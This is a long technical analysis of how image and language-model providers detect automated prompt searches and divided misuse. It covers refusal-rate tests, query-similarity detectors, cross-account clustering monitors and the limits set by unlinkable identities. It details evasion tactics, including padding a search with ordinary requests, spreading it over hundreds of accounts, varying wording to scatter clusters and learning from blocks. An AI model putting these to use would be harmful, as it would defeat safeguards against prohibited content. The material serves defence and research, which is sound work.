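The cosine of the angle between two changes is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if the second reverses the first. Suppose an attacker sends three random variations on one picture, x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, because the picture x cancels out. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random variations of the same size are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the cosine between the changes is close to −0.5. The cosines for one of the attacks Park and colleagues examined have a peak there. The values for ordinary pictures are much more spread out.

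The detector collects the last 256 of these values, which takes 258 queries, and a neural network classifies their distribution. Park and colleagues trained it on some classifiers and tested it on others, using six attacks. It detected between 99.42% and 100% of the attack sequences. It was less reliable at identifying the attack method, and in one case was right only 5.6% of the time, but a provider can act without knowing the method.

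With embeddings in place of pictures, this measure could distinguish a person from a program within one family of prompts. If a program makes many variations on one parent, the values would tend towards −0.5, as they do for pictures. If a person revises the latest version each time, the values would tend towards 0 when the revisions are unrelated, and would be positive when they keep going in one direction, such as making the picture darker each time. Real embeddings are unlikely to behave this neatly. The measure would be useless on an account's whole history, because three unrelated prompts also give about −0.5 on average.

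The detector must first remove exact repeats, because the change between two identical prompts is zero and has no direction. Even the largest RISE scenes have only about 280 different prompts, so a detector that needed 258 from one family would often detect the search too late. A smaller window would give a noisier distribution.

Lee and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, uses the classifier's outputs instead. It first groups similar queries, then examines the probabilities the classifier gave for each label and whether they depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the classifier's last answer, which leaves a pattern in the outputs. Frames from a surveillance camera may look almost identical, but they aren't chosen this way.

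The second stage filters out false positives, so the first can use a looser threshold. On sequences that mixed ordinary and attack queries, the method found all the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 6%. An earlier detector that relied on similarity alone found 97% of them, with a false-positive rate of 42%. Six percent is still far too high for automatic suspensions, but the comparison suggests that the order of the answers is useful evidence.

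An image provider has similar numbers in the scores from its prompt and image filters, even if it never shows them to customers. But unlike a surveillance camera, image customers look at each picture and then decide what to change. Their requests therefore depend on earlier answers, as an attacker's do, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Attackers and honest customers who revise a prompt repeatedly are usually trying to change different things. Someone adjusting the icing on a birthday cake has no reason to move the score for sexual content, so it would vary at random. An attacker and a customer whose harmless prompt was refused both want a lower score from the prompt filter, but the attacker also wants the picture to keep its prohibited content. In an attacker's search, the prompt score might therefore fall while the image score stays high, whereas an honest customer's scores should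 both be low once a prompt gets through. Nobody seems to have tried this method, which only works if the image filter gives a useful score to pictures it has passed.

### The trade-off with false positives

A provider whose detector misses rephrased prompts can always lower the similarity it requires. Hooda and colleagues examined what this costs. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each query to whole numbers and flags it if an earlier query gave the same result. The attacker adds random variations with a standard deviation of β, so a larger β means more varied queries. With a single feature, the detection rate has this upper limit:

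detection rate ≤ 1 − 2 × (1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Some values show how the limit behaves:

| Spread of the attack queries (β) | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

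Accepting a hundred times as many false positives raises the limit by only six percentage points in the last row. Varied queries do far more damage to detection than a strict limit on false positives does. (With more than one feature, the published formula is looser than it needs to be, because it counts a query as missed only if every feature changes. Under the model's own rule, a change in one feature is enough.)

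Hooda and colleagues then drop the rounding and allow any extractor that keeps similar queries close together. The detection rate can't exceed the probability that a random vector z, with as many dimensions as the query, satisfies

‖z‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × (M / β) / (1 − false-positive rate)

M is the average distance between two ordinary queries. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the extractor stretches distances. The limit falls when attack queries spread out or ordinary queries lie closer together.

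The test covered up to a million images from each of two collections and used features from Blacklight and PIHA, two hash-based detectors. Across all thresholds, higher detection rates came with more false positives, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries became more varied.

The mathematics concerns small numerical changes to pictures and applies to prompts only as an analogy. But similarity between queries is a weaker sign of a search on an image generator. Customers change a few terms at a time, so ordinary queries are also close together. Recent searches have also become more varied, with an average similarity of 0.54 to 0.64 in RISE scenes, compared with 0.81 in the older RPG-RT.

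Consecutive versions of an ordinary customer's prompt may even be more similar to each other than the prompts in an automated search. Suppose similarity averages 0.8 for the customer's pairs and 0.6 for the search's, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 would then match 84% of the customer's pairs and 16% of the search's. No threshold on single pairs would separate the two, because any value low enough to match most of the search's pairs would also match nearly all of the customer's. A provider would do better to use a low threshold only to group prompts into families, and then decide which families to flag from their size, shape and refusals.

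### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Adaptive attacks have greatly weakened several early detectors. In the toughest test run by Blacklight's designers, the attacker knew most of the detector's settings and still never succeeded within 100,000 queries. Two years later, Li, Zhang and colleagues tried a newer adaptive attack, which succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA.

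The same attack succeeded 4.1% of the time against QPA. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can keep each query just far enough from its nearest neighbour to avoid being flagged, but that the queries together still form a recognisable tree. Lee and colleagues report that their method holds up against this attack too. Park and colleagues found their method much more robust than earlier detectors in two adaptive tests.

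Like Blacklight's, these results come from the designers' own tests on image classifiers. The attack also predates QPA and was a response to detectors that compare one query with another, so it is weaker evidence about an attacker who tries to disguise a whole family of queries. Someone will probably find a way to weaken the newer designs too. They would still be useful, because an attacker who has to spend effort on disguise has less left for the search.

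It is uncertain how much evading detection would hinder a search that uses prompts. In Blacklight's toughest test, the attacker evaded detection only by altering the queries so much that the answers no longer helped the search. RISE can vary its wording without this problem, since varied prompts made it more successful in White Circle's experiment. The problem may still exist for the pictures, which have to keep showing the same prohibited content however much the prompts change. A detector that compares pictures would need to recognise that content in a new setting, and dhash's 67% false-positive rate on video frames is a rough indication of how many ordinary customers it might also match.

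## Detecting searches spread over many accounts or mixed with ordinary requests

An attacker can also hide a search without changing its prompts, by dividing the requests among accounts or surrounding them with harmless ones. Both methods weaken a refusal score, which works best when one account sends the whole search and does little else. The provider still receives the requests, but it has to look for them across accounts or among the harmless ones.

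| Form of evasion | What it hides | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many accounts | The total number of requests and refusals | New accounts, each with payment details and verification | Related prompts on accounts with no obvious connection; shared cards, network addresses or sign-up dates |
| Slow requests | Bursts and high hourly volume | Days or weeks | The same refusals and related prompts, if the provider keeps its records long enough |
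| Added ordinary requests | A high share of refusals | The price of the extra pictures, and more time under a rate limit | The same number of refusals and the same prompt families |
| Stolen or resold access | The attacker's identity and the newness of the account | The price of the access, and the risk that the owner notices | A sudden change in an established account's habits |

Sending calls more slowly does little to evade a detection score that ignores time. It also makes the search more likely to run into a new model or a stricter filter, which may make the attacker's results from earlier prompts useless. But spreading the calls over many accounts removes most of the delay. With 300 accounts each sending one call an hour, a search of 4,000 calls takes about 13 hours.

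### Adding ordinary requests

Suppose again that the filters refuse 2% of ordinary requests and 40% of a search's requests. If 90% of an account's requests are ordinary and the rest belong to a search, its overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. Under the original sequential test, the account's score falls by about 0.29 per request on average, so only an unlucky run of refusals can raise the alarm. Such a run occurs about once in 10,000 requests, by which time the search has made about 1,000 calls, a quarter of a RISE run.

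The provider can tune the test to a refusal rate of 5.8%. A refusal then adds ln(0.058/0.02) = 1.06 to the score, and a pass subtracts 0.04. The padded account's score rises by about 0.025 per request and reaches the alarm after about 460 requests, some 46 of them from the search. The following figures assume that the provider retunes the test for each level of padding:

| Ordinary share of requests | Refusal rate | Requests before an alarm | Search calls among them | Pictures needed for 4,000 search calls |
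|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 13 | 13 | 4,000 |
| Half | 21% | 35 | 18 | 8,000 |
| Nine in ten | 5.8% | 460 | 46 | 40,000 |
| 99 in 100 | 2.4% | 33,000 | 330 | 400,000 |

Even 330 calls is only 8% of a full RISE run, so the retuned test would catch the search early, but it would also flag harmless customers. A test tuned to 5.8% tends to flag any account with more than about 3.6% of its requests refused. A horror film studio with a 20% refusal rate would trigger it after about 60 requests, and a customer with a 5% rate after about 730. In the last row, the threshold is 2.2%, and harmless customers' refusal rates surely differ by more than that. Heavy padding therefore defeats a detector that uses only the refusal rate.

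Padding a search with ordinary requests is also expensive. At $0.013 for a medium-quality picture, 36,000 ordinary pictures cost $468, nine times as much as the search itself. Under a limit of 20 images a minute, they lengthen the job from 3.3 hours to 33. With 99 ordinary requests for each search call, the extra pictures cost over $5,000 and the job takes two weeks.

The provider can avoid much of the dilution by keeping an account's most suspicious requests and ignoring the rest. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Their attacker splits a prohibited question about biology or computer security into harmless-looking questions and mixes these with unrelated ones. A detector that checks only a user's latest prompts fails, because the unrelated questions push the relevant ones out of the range it checks.

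Their own detector works as follows:

1. A safety classifier gives each prompt a score for harmfulness.
2. The detector keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts together and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.
4. If so, the service refuses the user's later requests.

Brown and colleagues compared this store with a classifier that judges each prompt separately. They set both to catch 90% of the harmful cases and measured precision, the share of flags that were right:

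| Harmful share of prompts | Precision, single prompts | Precision, stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Padding ruins the single-prompt classifier but hardly affects the store. However, more than four in five of the store's flags were still wrong, so it could select accounts for a closer look but not for suspension. (The paper also lists false-positive rates above 80%. Each is exactly one minus the precision, so they seem to be shares of flags and not of innocent users.)

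The store should suit an image service better in one respect, because many prompts in a search fail a filter outright, whereas the pieces of a split-up question look harmless one at a time. After 460 requests, the account with nine-tenths padding would have about 27 refusals, 18 of them from the search and about the same few scenes. An ordinary account would have about nine, on whatever subjects its owner tried. Padding doesn't break up prompt families either, since unrelated prompts join other families or none.

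### The cost in accounts

When a detector closes accounts, its strength against a search split across many accounts is the number of accounts the attacker needs to finish. If the provider closes each account after 13 requests, a search of 4,000 requests needs about 308 accounts.

That figure assumes an immediate reaction, and it collapses if the provider is slow:

| When the provider stops the account | Calls per account | Accounts for 4,000 calls |
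|---|---|---|
| At the alarm | 13 | 308 |
| After one more batch of 15 parallel calls | 28 | 143 |
| At an hourly review, with 20 images a minute | 1,200 | 4 |
| After seven days, with 20 images a minute | About 200,000 | 1 |

Reducing the number of requests a detector needs from 13 to 10 would mean a searcher needs about 90 more accounts, but only if the provider acts on the alarm automatically. It would make no difference if the provider reviewed alarms hourly.

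The price of an account determines whether needing 308 of them is a serious obstacle. If each one needs $5 of credit, the lowest paid threshold reported for OpenAI, the attacker must deposit $1,540 but uses only about $52 of it on pictures. The provider's refund rules determine whether the attacker loses the rest. With hourly reviews and four accounts, the pictures would use up the minimum credit anyway, so the extra accounts would cost almost nothing.

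This sum doesn't include the effort of obtaining 308 payment cards and passing any identity checks. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade their detector by changing accounts, but argue that this has operational costs and may create new anomalies. They suggest that providers could use stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to obtain, perhaps building on existing know-your-customer rules for banks. Such checks would also burden ordinary customers.

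Someone who already has finished strategies needs far fewer accounts. In its second phase, RISE succeeded on GPT-Image-2 once in 90 calls, and at that rate each prohibited picture would take about seven accounts. At the higher rate on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, each would take about three.

Chen and colleagues used the same measure for image classifiers and concluded that an attacker would need "at least 200 accounts" to produce one adversarial picture. That figure is rounded down from 288, the average number of detections for whichever of their two attacks triggered fewer. They then altered the other attack in several ways to make its queries less alike. This reduced the number of accounts needed, but every version still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

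A prompt search would use up fewer accounts under their detector because it is much shorter. If the detector needs 50 earlier prompts about one scene, as in the version adapted for prompts, the 2,500 calls of RISE's evolution phase would use up four to six accounts. Under the refusal test, they would use up 192. Accounts that each handle only part of a scene might never collect 50 related prompts. Lee and colleagues also point out this weakness of account-level detection, which a shared store like Blacklight's avoids.

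### Evidence that links accounts

Account linking means inferring that one party runs several accounts. The evidence includes a shared payment card or billing address, a shared network address, the same sign-up date, and activity at the same times. Most of this evidence also has innocent explanations. Thousands of students at a university may share a few network addresses, and thirty of them may sign up in the same hour for a class.

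Linking accounts by a shared trait can produce many false matches, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and any two unrelated ones have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some trait. The accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 pairs share the trait by chance. A search spread over 300 accounts would add only about 45,000 matching pairs, even if all 300 shared the trait.

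The odds improve enormously if the provider first selects accounts that already look suspicious. A thousand flagged accounts form about 500,000 pairs, and among these the provider should expect half a coincidence. A trait that is useless for searching the whole customer base can therefore be strong evidence among accounts that have set off the refusal alarm. (Flagged accounts aren't a random sample, so the real number of coincidences would be higher. Customers of one badly designed application, for example, might all be refused for the same reason and all share its network address.)

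A divided search may also produce an unusual number of alarms. Suppose 100,000 customers join in a week. If refusals were independent, the refusal test would wrongly flag about one of them early on. If one refusal makes the next likely, as in the earlier example where 1 in 400 new customers triggered the alarm almost at once, the test would wrongly flag about 250. Another 300 alarms from a search would roughly double the total, and a provider might blame a bad filter update. The provider could tell the two causes apart by subject, since the search's alarms would all concern a handful of scenes.

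A provider could also link accounts through the search's dependence on earlier answers, which the attacker can't easily remove. Suppose twenty accounts run the blue apple search. One gets an apple in bluish light, and soon several others send variations on the prompt that produced it. Unless that prompt was public, the accounts must have exchanged information. If the program waits for every score before it writes the next generation, the accounts will also pause and resume together. A provider could test for shared information by checking whether new prompts on one account resemble another account's recent successes more closely than that account's recent failures. No study appears to have tried this. RISE would be hard to detect this way because it varies strategies and runs several lines of the search in parallel, so its accounts wouldn't show clear generations.

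People also share prompts openly. If someone posts a working prompt on a forum, hundreds of readers may try it and reword it, leaving related prompts on many accounts within a few hours. These readers have separate cards, separate networks and accounts of different ages, and some may only be curious. A provider that linked accounts by prompts alone would mistake them for one attacker. Related prompts are good evidence that accounts share information, but the provider needs payment, network or timing data to argue that they share an owner.

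### Clustering requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for related requests across accounts while the service is running. In the paper's attacks, AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line, carry out hacking tasks. A supervisor model divides each task into pieces that look like ordinary engineering work and gives each piece to a separate agent without stating the purpose. The supervisor couldn't solve any of the chosen tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when stronger agents did the pieces. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

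For each new request, the cross-account detector does the following:

1. The standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the request and its context into an embedding.
3. The detector compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster keeps its suspicious requests, without duplicates, in order of score.
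5. If the highest few scores add up to more than a threshold, or the new request is very suspicious on its own, a language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

The addition in the last step matters most when a search is divided among accounts. Ten requests from ten accounts may each be too mild to justify action, but together they can trigger a review. Because the detector compares each request only with cluster centres, about 99% of requests pass through with negligible delay.

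Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They measured false positives as the share of harmless conversations in which the system refused something. With 10 times as many harmless conversations, the new detector caught 81% to 87% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the standard monitor caught 75% with a rate of 2.7%. With 100 times as many, the new detector caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both with a rate of about 1.5%. When set to catch 85% of attacks at that scale, the new detector had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and the standard monitor 9%.

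This is a real improvement but still far short of what an image service needs. Prompt searches would make up far less than 1% of requests, and the detector's advantage had already narrowed as background traffic grew from 10 to 100 times the attack traffic. At OpenAI's volume, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would mean 60 million wrong refusals a week. A provider would therefore have to use such clusters to choose what to review, and probably cluster only requests that a filter has refused or nearly refused.

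In the researchers' own attempts to break the detector, six people attacked successive versions for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters, and used 1,159 user IDs. The detector also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. People looking for a jailbreak kept trying variations of the same attack, even after changing user IDs. The chance of a flag rose as related attempts built up in other sessions, but the length of a conversation made little difference after its early part. This result should apply to prompt searches better than the figures for divided hacking tasks do, because a prompt search also consists of repeated variations.

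The attackers also found that varying the vocabulary could scatter one attack's requests over neighbouring clusters and delay the review. In response, Brown and colleagues had the detector compare each request with a set of related clusters. RISE's varied wording would probably scatter its requests in the same way, but checking related clusters brings more unrelated customers into each comparison.

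### When the provider can't link the accounts

Sometimes no analysis of the requests can reveal which accounts belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit for language models. Their attacker splits the task of writing a prohibited program into permitted parts, requests each part through an identity that the provider can't connect to the others, and assembles the answers elsewhere.

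Suppose three accounts ask for parts A, B and C. A single attacker might control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers might each need one part for their own work. The provider's log is the same in both cases, so any detector makes the same decisions. Embeddings, classifier scores and draft answers don't help, because the service computes them from the same requests.

Sun and colleagues then calculate what it costs to stop such an attacker anyway. They assume that ordinary customers also request every part, that the detector can't tell the attacker's request from theirs, and that the attacker tries each part once. The lowest attack success rate that any detector can guarantee across all tasks is then

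success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of innocent requests that the detector blocks during the attack. D is the number it would have to block, at least, to stop every task. Blocking one part of a task is enough to stop it, so the detector should block the part that the fewest innocent customers request. D is the total number of innocent requests for those parts, summed over all tasks.

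The benchmark has 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse to do directly. Together they need 365 parts, for which the researchers collected 11,393 innocent requests. D is 1,998, so even a detector that recognises every part perfectly has to block 17.5% of the innocent requests to stop every task. If it is allowed to block only 1% of them (about 114), the formula gives a success rate of about 94%.

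A provider can defend itself better if ordinary customers return under accounts it recognises, because it can then block requests from newcomers. In the most favourable case, this stopped every attack while blocking 0.8% of innocent requests. But an attacker who could try again succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen, even without learning from which requests were allowed or blocked.

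Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one with no defence and one that knew exactly what each request would provide. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the innocent requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these caps. The best realistic detector within them let 97.6% of attacks succeed. The policy with perfect knowledge could stop every attack if it pooled all accounts, but it then blocked 22% of the innocent requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, every attack succeeded.

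Their list included a version of the clustering detector, which stopped nothing within the caps. This is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, who hid their attacks among general coding and web conversations, because Sun and colleagues used a much harder test that compared each attack request with innocent requests for the same thing. However, those innocent requests were generated for the test, and nobody knows how often real customers ask for the same parts as attackers.

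### How far the limit applies to prompt searches

The proof depends on the attacker's requests looking just like innocent ones. A prompt search usually fails this condition, for several reasons.

A search spread over many accounts still produces refusals. At a 40% refusal rate, 4,000 calls bring 1,600 refusals however many accounts share them, compared with 80 for the same number of ordinary requests. The refusals distinguish the search's requests from those of most customers with similar interests, but they don't show who owns the accounts.

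A search's later prompts also depend on earlier answers. In the example with parts A, B and C, the attacker could have written all three requests in advance, so the log looks the same whether or not anyone combines the answers. By contrast, twenty accounts running a blue apple search would send different prompts if they exchanged results than if they didn't. The log therefore contains some evidence of the exchange, although it may be faint.

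A search also needs far more prompts than the benchmark's tasks, which have two to six parts each. A RISE run sends some 1,300 different prompts. Every success in a search is a single image that breaks the rules, so a better image filter can catch it without any history, whereas no filter can flag part of a task that is harmless on its own.

The limit matters more once the provider has found a suspicious prompt family and must decide which accounts to act against. With a store shared by all accounts, the refusal test can run on the whole family, so dividing the search among 300 accounts doesn't delay detection. If nobody else is asking about the subject, the test still needs only about 13 requests. But if nine in ten requests in the family come from unrelated customers, for example because a new film has made the subject popular, the attacker gets padding without paying for it. The family's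 refusal rate then falls to 5.8%, and the test needs about 460 requests.

Blocking the whole family then harms those strangers, which is the trade-off in the formula. The harm is small if 20 other customers request the subject in a week, but it may be unacceptable if the subject is a well-known politician whom 20,000 customers want to draw. Political images are probably the worst case, because a search for them also triggers few refusals.

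Much the same limit applies to someone who already has a finished prompt and submits it once from a new account. The provider then sees few refusals, no later prompts to compare and no family of related prompts, so it depends on its filters.

Sun and colleagues list some remedies that use information from outside the requests or make searches harder to run. These include reliable identity checks, payment, reputation, limits on attempts, and privacy-preserving credentials, which could let a customer prove something about their identity without revealing all of it. Payment records are the most practical of these for an image provider because it already has them.

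### Stolen access and groups of accounts in practice

Payment records can also point to the wrong person when accounts are stolen. In the case Microsoft calls Storm-2139, hackers collected customers' logins from public sources and used them to reach AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, according to Claims Journal (2025). They altered what the services could do and sold access to other groups, with instructions for making harmful content. The results included sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, hosts slides on the case that mention stolen keys and tokens, which programs use to identify themselves to a service, and a proxy service among the tools.

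Linking accounts by card or billing address doesn't connect stolen accounts, because each belongs to a different innocent customer. Checking for new accounts doesn't help either, because stolen ones may be years old. But a stolen account's behaviour changes, so comparing it with its own past is more useful than comparing it with other customers. If a company that has only ever summarised invoices suddenly requests thousands of pictures, either it has started a new project or someone else is using its key. A provider could also link stolen accounts that share a proxy, if the proxy sends their requests from the same network addresses or in the same unusual format.

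Anvilogic, a security company, divides the network into creators who developed the tools, providers who modified and distributed them, and users who made the content. Since the sellers supplied instructions, many users may never have needed to search for prompts themselves. A log of their requests could contain groups of similar prompts with relatively few refusals, sent by people who had never met. Closing one account would remove one stolen login but leave the sellers in business. Microsoft instead sued, obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation, and later named the main developers in an amended complaint, according to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*.

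OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several groups of accounts that the company banned for scams and covert influence campaigns. These cases show what investigators can learn when people use a service for their daily work. One small group was active mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's network address. Its members drafted emails for a supposed Hong Kong company but wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

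An automated search leaves investigators much less evidence. Its activity doesn't follow working hours unless someone starts and stops it by hand, the language of its prompts depends on the program's settings, and it is unlikely to include personal requests such as questions about tax. Investigators could also compare the accounts' output with material on public websites and social media, as OpenAI did with a group whose texts appeared on the channels of a Russian-linked network, but pictures from a prompt search may never appear in public.

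Anthropic handled a case closer to the divided attacks in the experiments. Brown and colleagues recount that attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets around the world and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions, and it banned the accounts involved. The case shows that a provider can connect requests that look harmless separately. But Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic's report doesn't specify how the attackers distributed the work among identities, so the case is weak evidence that the company could have linked several hundred accounts that had only their prompts in common.

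## Responding without helping the search

Banning accounts, as Anthropic did in that case, is the most severe of several responses. A provider that suspects a prompt search can also log it more closely, slow it down or make it fail more often. The choice matters because the search program learns from whatever it gets back, which can include the provider's reaction.

### Responses in order of severity

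| Response | Effect on a search | Harm to a wrongly flagged user | What it tells the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | None, but it gives reviewers evidence | Some loss of privacy | Nothing |
| Slower service | Fewer generations a day | Longer waits | Little, since busy servers also slow down |
| Stricter filtering | Fewer successes to learn from | More refusals of harmless prompts | Prompts that used to work now fail |
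| Identity check | Makes each new account more expensive | Extra effort, and no service for people who can't or won't comply | The account looks suspicious |
| Human review | None until the reviewer decides | A stranger reads private prompts | Nothing until the reviewer decides |
| Suspension | Stops one account for a while | Lost work, perhaps for a whole company | The provider has detected this account |
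| Ban | Stops one account for good | Permanent loss of the service, and sometimes of others | The same, with more certainty |

Google's published steps for its Gemini API cover much of this range. Google may email customers to ask about their use, temporarily limit or suspend their access or, as a last resort for serious violations, close their accounts. It also keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse. A RISE run of 4,000 calls fits within that period if it averages about 73 or more calls a day.

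For language models, Google Cloud has said it may log activity more closely once its classifiers detect something suspicious. This protects most customers' privacy, but the provider can't compare new prompts with those sent before the closer logging began.

Emailing the customer warns the attacker if the attacker owns the account, but if the account is stolen, the email reaches the victim, who needs to know quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a company that normally spent $180 a month until a thief used its account to generate images and text, running up those charges in 48 hours.

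The mildest step on OpenAI's list for GPT-5 is to delay the answer to a suspicious user while the service runs more checks. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that the company has found a violation. An image service could hold back pictures from flagged accounts until a stricter judge has examined them. If that judge caught 71% of explicit pictures, like the best-calibrated one in the RISE study, someone with finished RISE strategies would need roughly 300 calls for each success on GPT-Image-2 instead of 90. A wrongly flagged customer would notice only a longer wait, unless the judge mistakenly rejected a harmless picture.

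OpenAI does ban people for misusing images. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, cites a statement to WIRED that the company acts against users who generate explicit deepfakes, including by banning their accounts. A mistaken ban can cost a customer much more than an image generator. Google's closures can extend to its other services, and in *My Google Cloud access has been completely restricted after using Gemini API*, a customer reports losing every Google Cloud service without warning. (This is one unverified forum post, and its writer didn't know what had triggered the restriction.)

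### How a response becomes feedback

In their experiments with divided programming tasks on language models, Sun and colleagues also measured how much an attacker can learn from seeing only which requests a service allows and which it blocks. The attacker could present each request in several ways and used a standard learning algorithm to estimate how often each way succeeded and increasingly choose the best one. Across 3,072 simulated settings, this attacker reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach and 99.8% for one who knew each way's true success rate in advance. The allow and block decisions therefore gave the attacker nearly all the information it needed to choose well.

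Even one retry can defeat a detector that looks effective. In a test that Sun and colleagues set up to favour the defence, a simple text classifier let 8.75% of attacks succeed when the attacker had one attempt at each part. When the attacker could retry each blocked part once, 98.75% succeeded.

An attacker learns from each block that an attempt failed. The provider learns much less, because it doesn't know whether it stopped an attacker or a customer.

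These figures come from divided text tasks and detectors that stayed fixed during the attack, so they don't predict how well an image search would do. A program like RISE already learns from the pictures it receives, and the attacker running it would also learn from suspensions how the detector works. If some accounts last an hour and others a week, the attacker can look for the difference between them.

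The response time of a refusal can also give away which filter blocked the request, as Villa, Mirza and Pöpper found in *Exposing the Guardrails* (2025).

### Telling the attacker less

A provider can make all its refusals look alike, with the same message, code and delay whichever filter acted. Villa and colleagues recommend sending each refusal after a time picked at random from the service's usual times for successful pictures. Adding an arbitrary random delay works less well, because refusals by later filters would still have a longer minimum time. The drawback of the recommended method is that ordinary customers wait several seconds for a refusal that the prompt filter could have sent almost at once.

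Villa and colleagues also suggest storing refused prompts for a limited time and automatically refusing exact repeats. This would make a search that sends every prompt three times less effective. OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 returned a picture for about 11% of sexual prompts. If every call independently had that chance, three calls would return at least one picture for about 30% of the prompts. With stored refusals, the figure would stay at 11%, because a prompt refused on the first call would also be refused on the next two. The real effect would be smaller, since some prompts nearly always pass and others never do. Storing refusals would also hurt honest customers, because someone whose harmless prompt happened to produce a picture that was refused couldn't retry the same prompt.

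The provider can also delay suspensions. If it closes all flagged accounts once a week, the attacker gets feedback only weekly and can't easily tell which requests caused the alarm. But a flagged account could finish many searches in that week, so delaying suspensions makes sense only if the provider immediately applies some less noticeable measure. For example, it could slow a flagged account to five images an hour and close it at the end of the day. The account would get at most 120 more images, enough for someone with finished RISE strategies to succeed about once on GPT-Image-2.

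Waiting also lets the provider act on a whole linked group at once. If it closes twenty accounts one at a time, the remaining accounts continue the search, and the attacker sees which ones the detector has missed so far. Closing all twenty at once removes that comparison and forces the attacker to replace them all. But some accounts in the group may belong to unrelated customers. If 5% of the accounts in a group of 300 were there by mistake, 15 customers would lose their accounts because of somebody else's search. A provider could slow down the whole group but close only the accounts that payment or network data also link.

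### What an honest user needs to know

Keeping the reason for a block secret is hard on customers who have done nothing wrong. In *OpenAI Access Blocked*, Nell (2025) describes testing prompts on Microsoft's Azure service when it blocked access over behaviour that might violate its content policy. Nell asked what had caused the block, whether it would end automatically and how to prevent one once the product was in use. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a developer complains that OpenAI shuts developers off without information or dialogue. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports a similar complaint from developers after Google suspended heavy users of Gemini and its coding tool Antigravity. They said that clear error messages would have been more appropriate than immediate suspensions.

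Some explanations help customers much more than attackers. Someone searching for prompts that produce nude pictures already knows why the service refuses them, so naming the category "sexual" reveals little. But the developer with the goth aerobics show would learn that the costumes were probably the problem. Few customers need a filter's confidence score, but an attacker can use it to tell whether a search is getting closer to passing the filter.

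Deciding whether to reveal which filter acted is harder. An honest customer can reasonably retry the same prompt if the image filter refused the picture, but should reword the prompt if the prompt filter refused it. The same information also helps an attacker's search. The provider could withhold it only from accounts with many refusals, but then its absence would show attackers that the provider had flagged them.

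When a provider suspends an account, it can state the rule it applied without describing its evidence. A notice citing "repeated attempts to make sexual images" tells the customer enough to dispute the decision, but doesn't reveal whether the detector counted refusals or compared prompts.

### A defence that changes during the search

A provider can also make the search's earlier results less useful by changing the defence while the search is running. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tried this on language models. In their method, a small second model rewrites every prompt before the main model receives it:

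1. Before deployment, the rewriter learns to turn disguised harmful prompts back into the plain requests behind them.
2. Further training rewards it when the main model answers harmless prompts well and refuses harmful ones.
3. Once the service is running, the method treats every prompt that the main model refuses as harmful. It recognises refusals by a list of 208 phrases.
4. After every five prompts, it adjusts the rewriter to strengthen such refusals. It also repeats some old training examples, so that the rewriter doesn't forget how to treat harmless prompts.

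An automated search sends many similar prompts in a row, which would push the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each adjustment g into a part that points the same way as recent adjustments, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. The rewriter then uses

g′ = 0.01 × g∥ + g⊥

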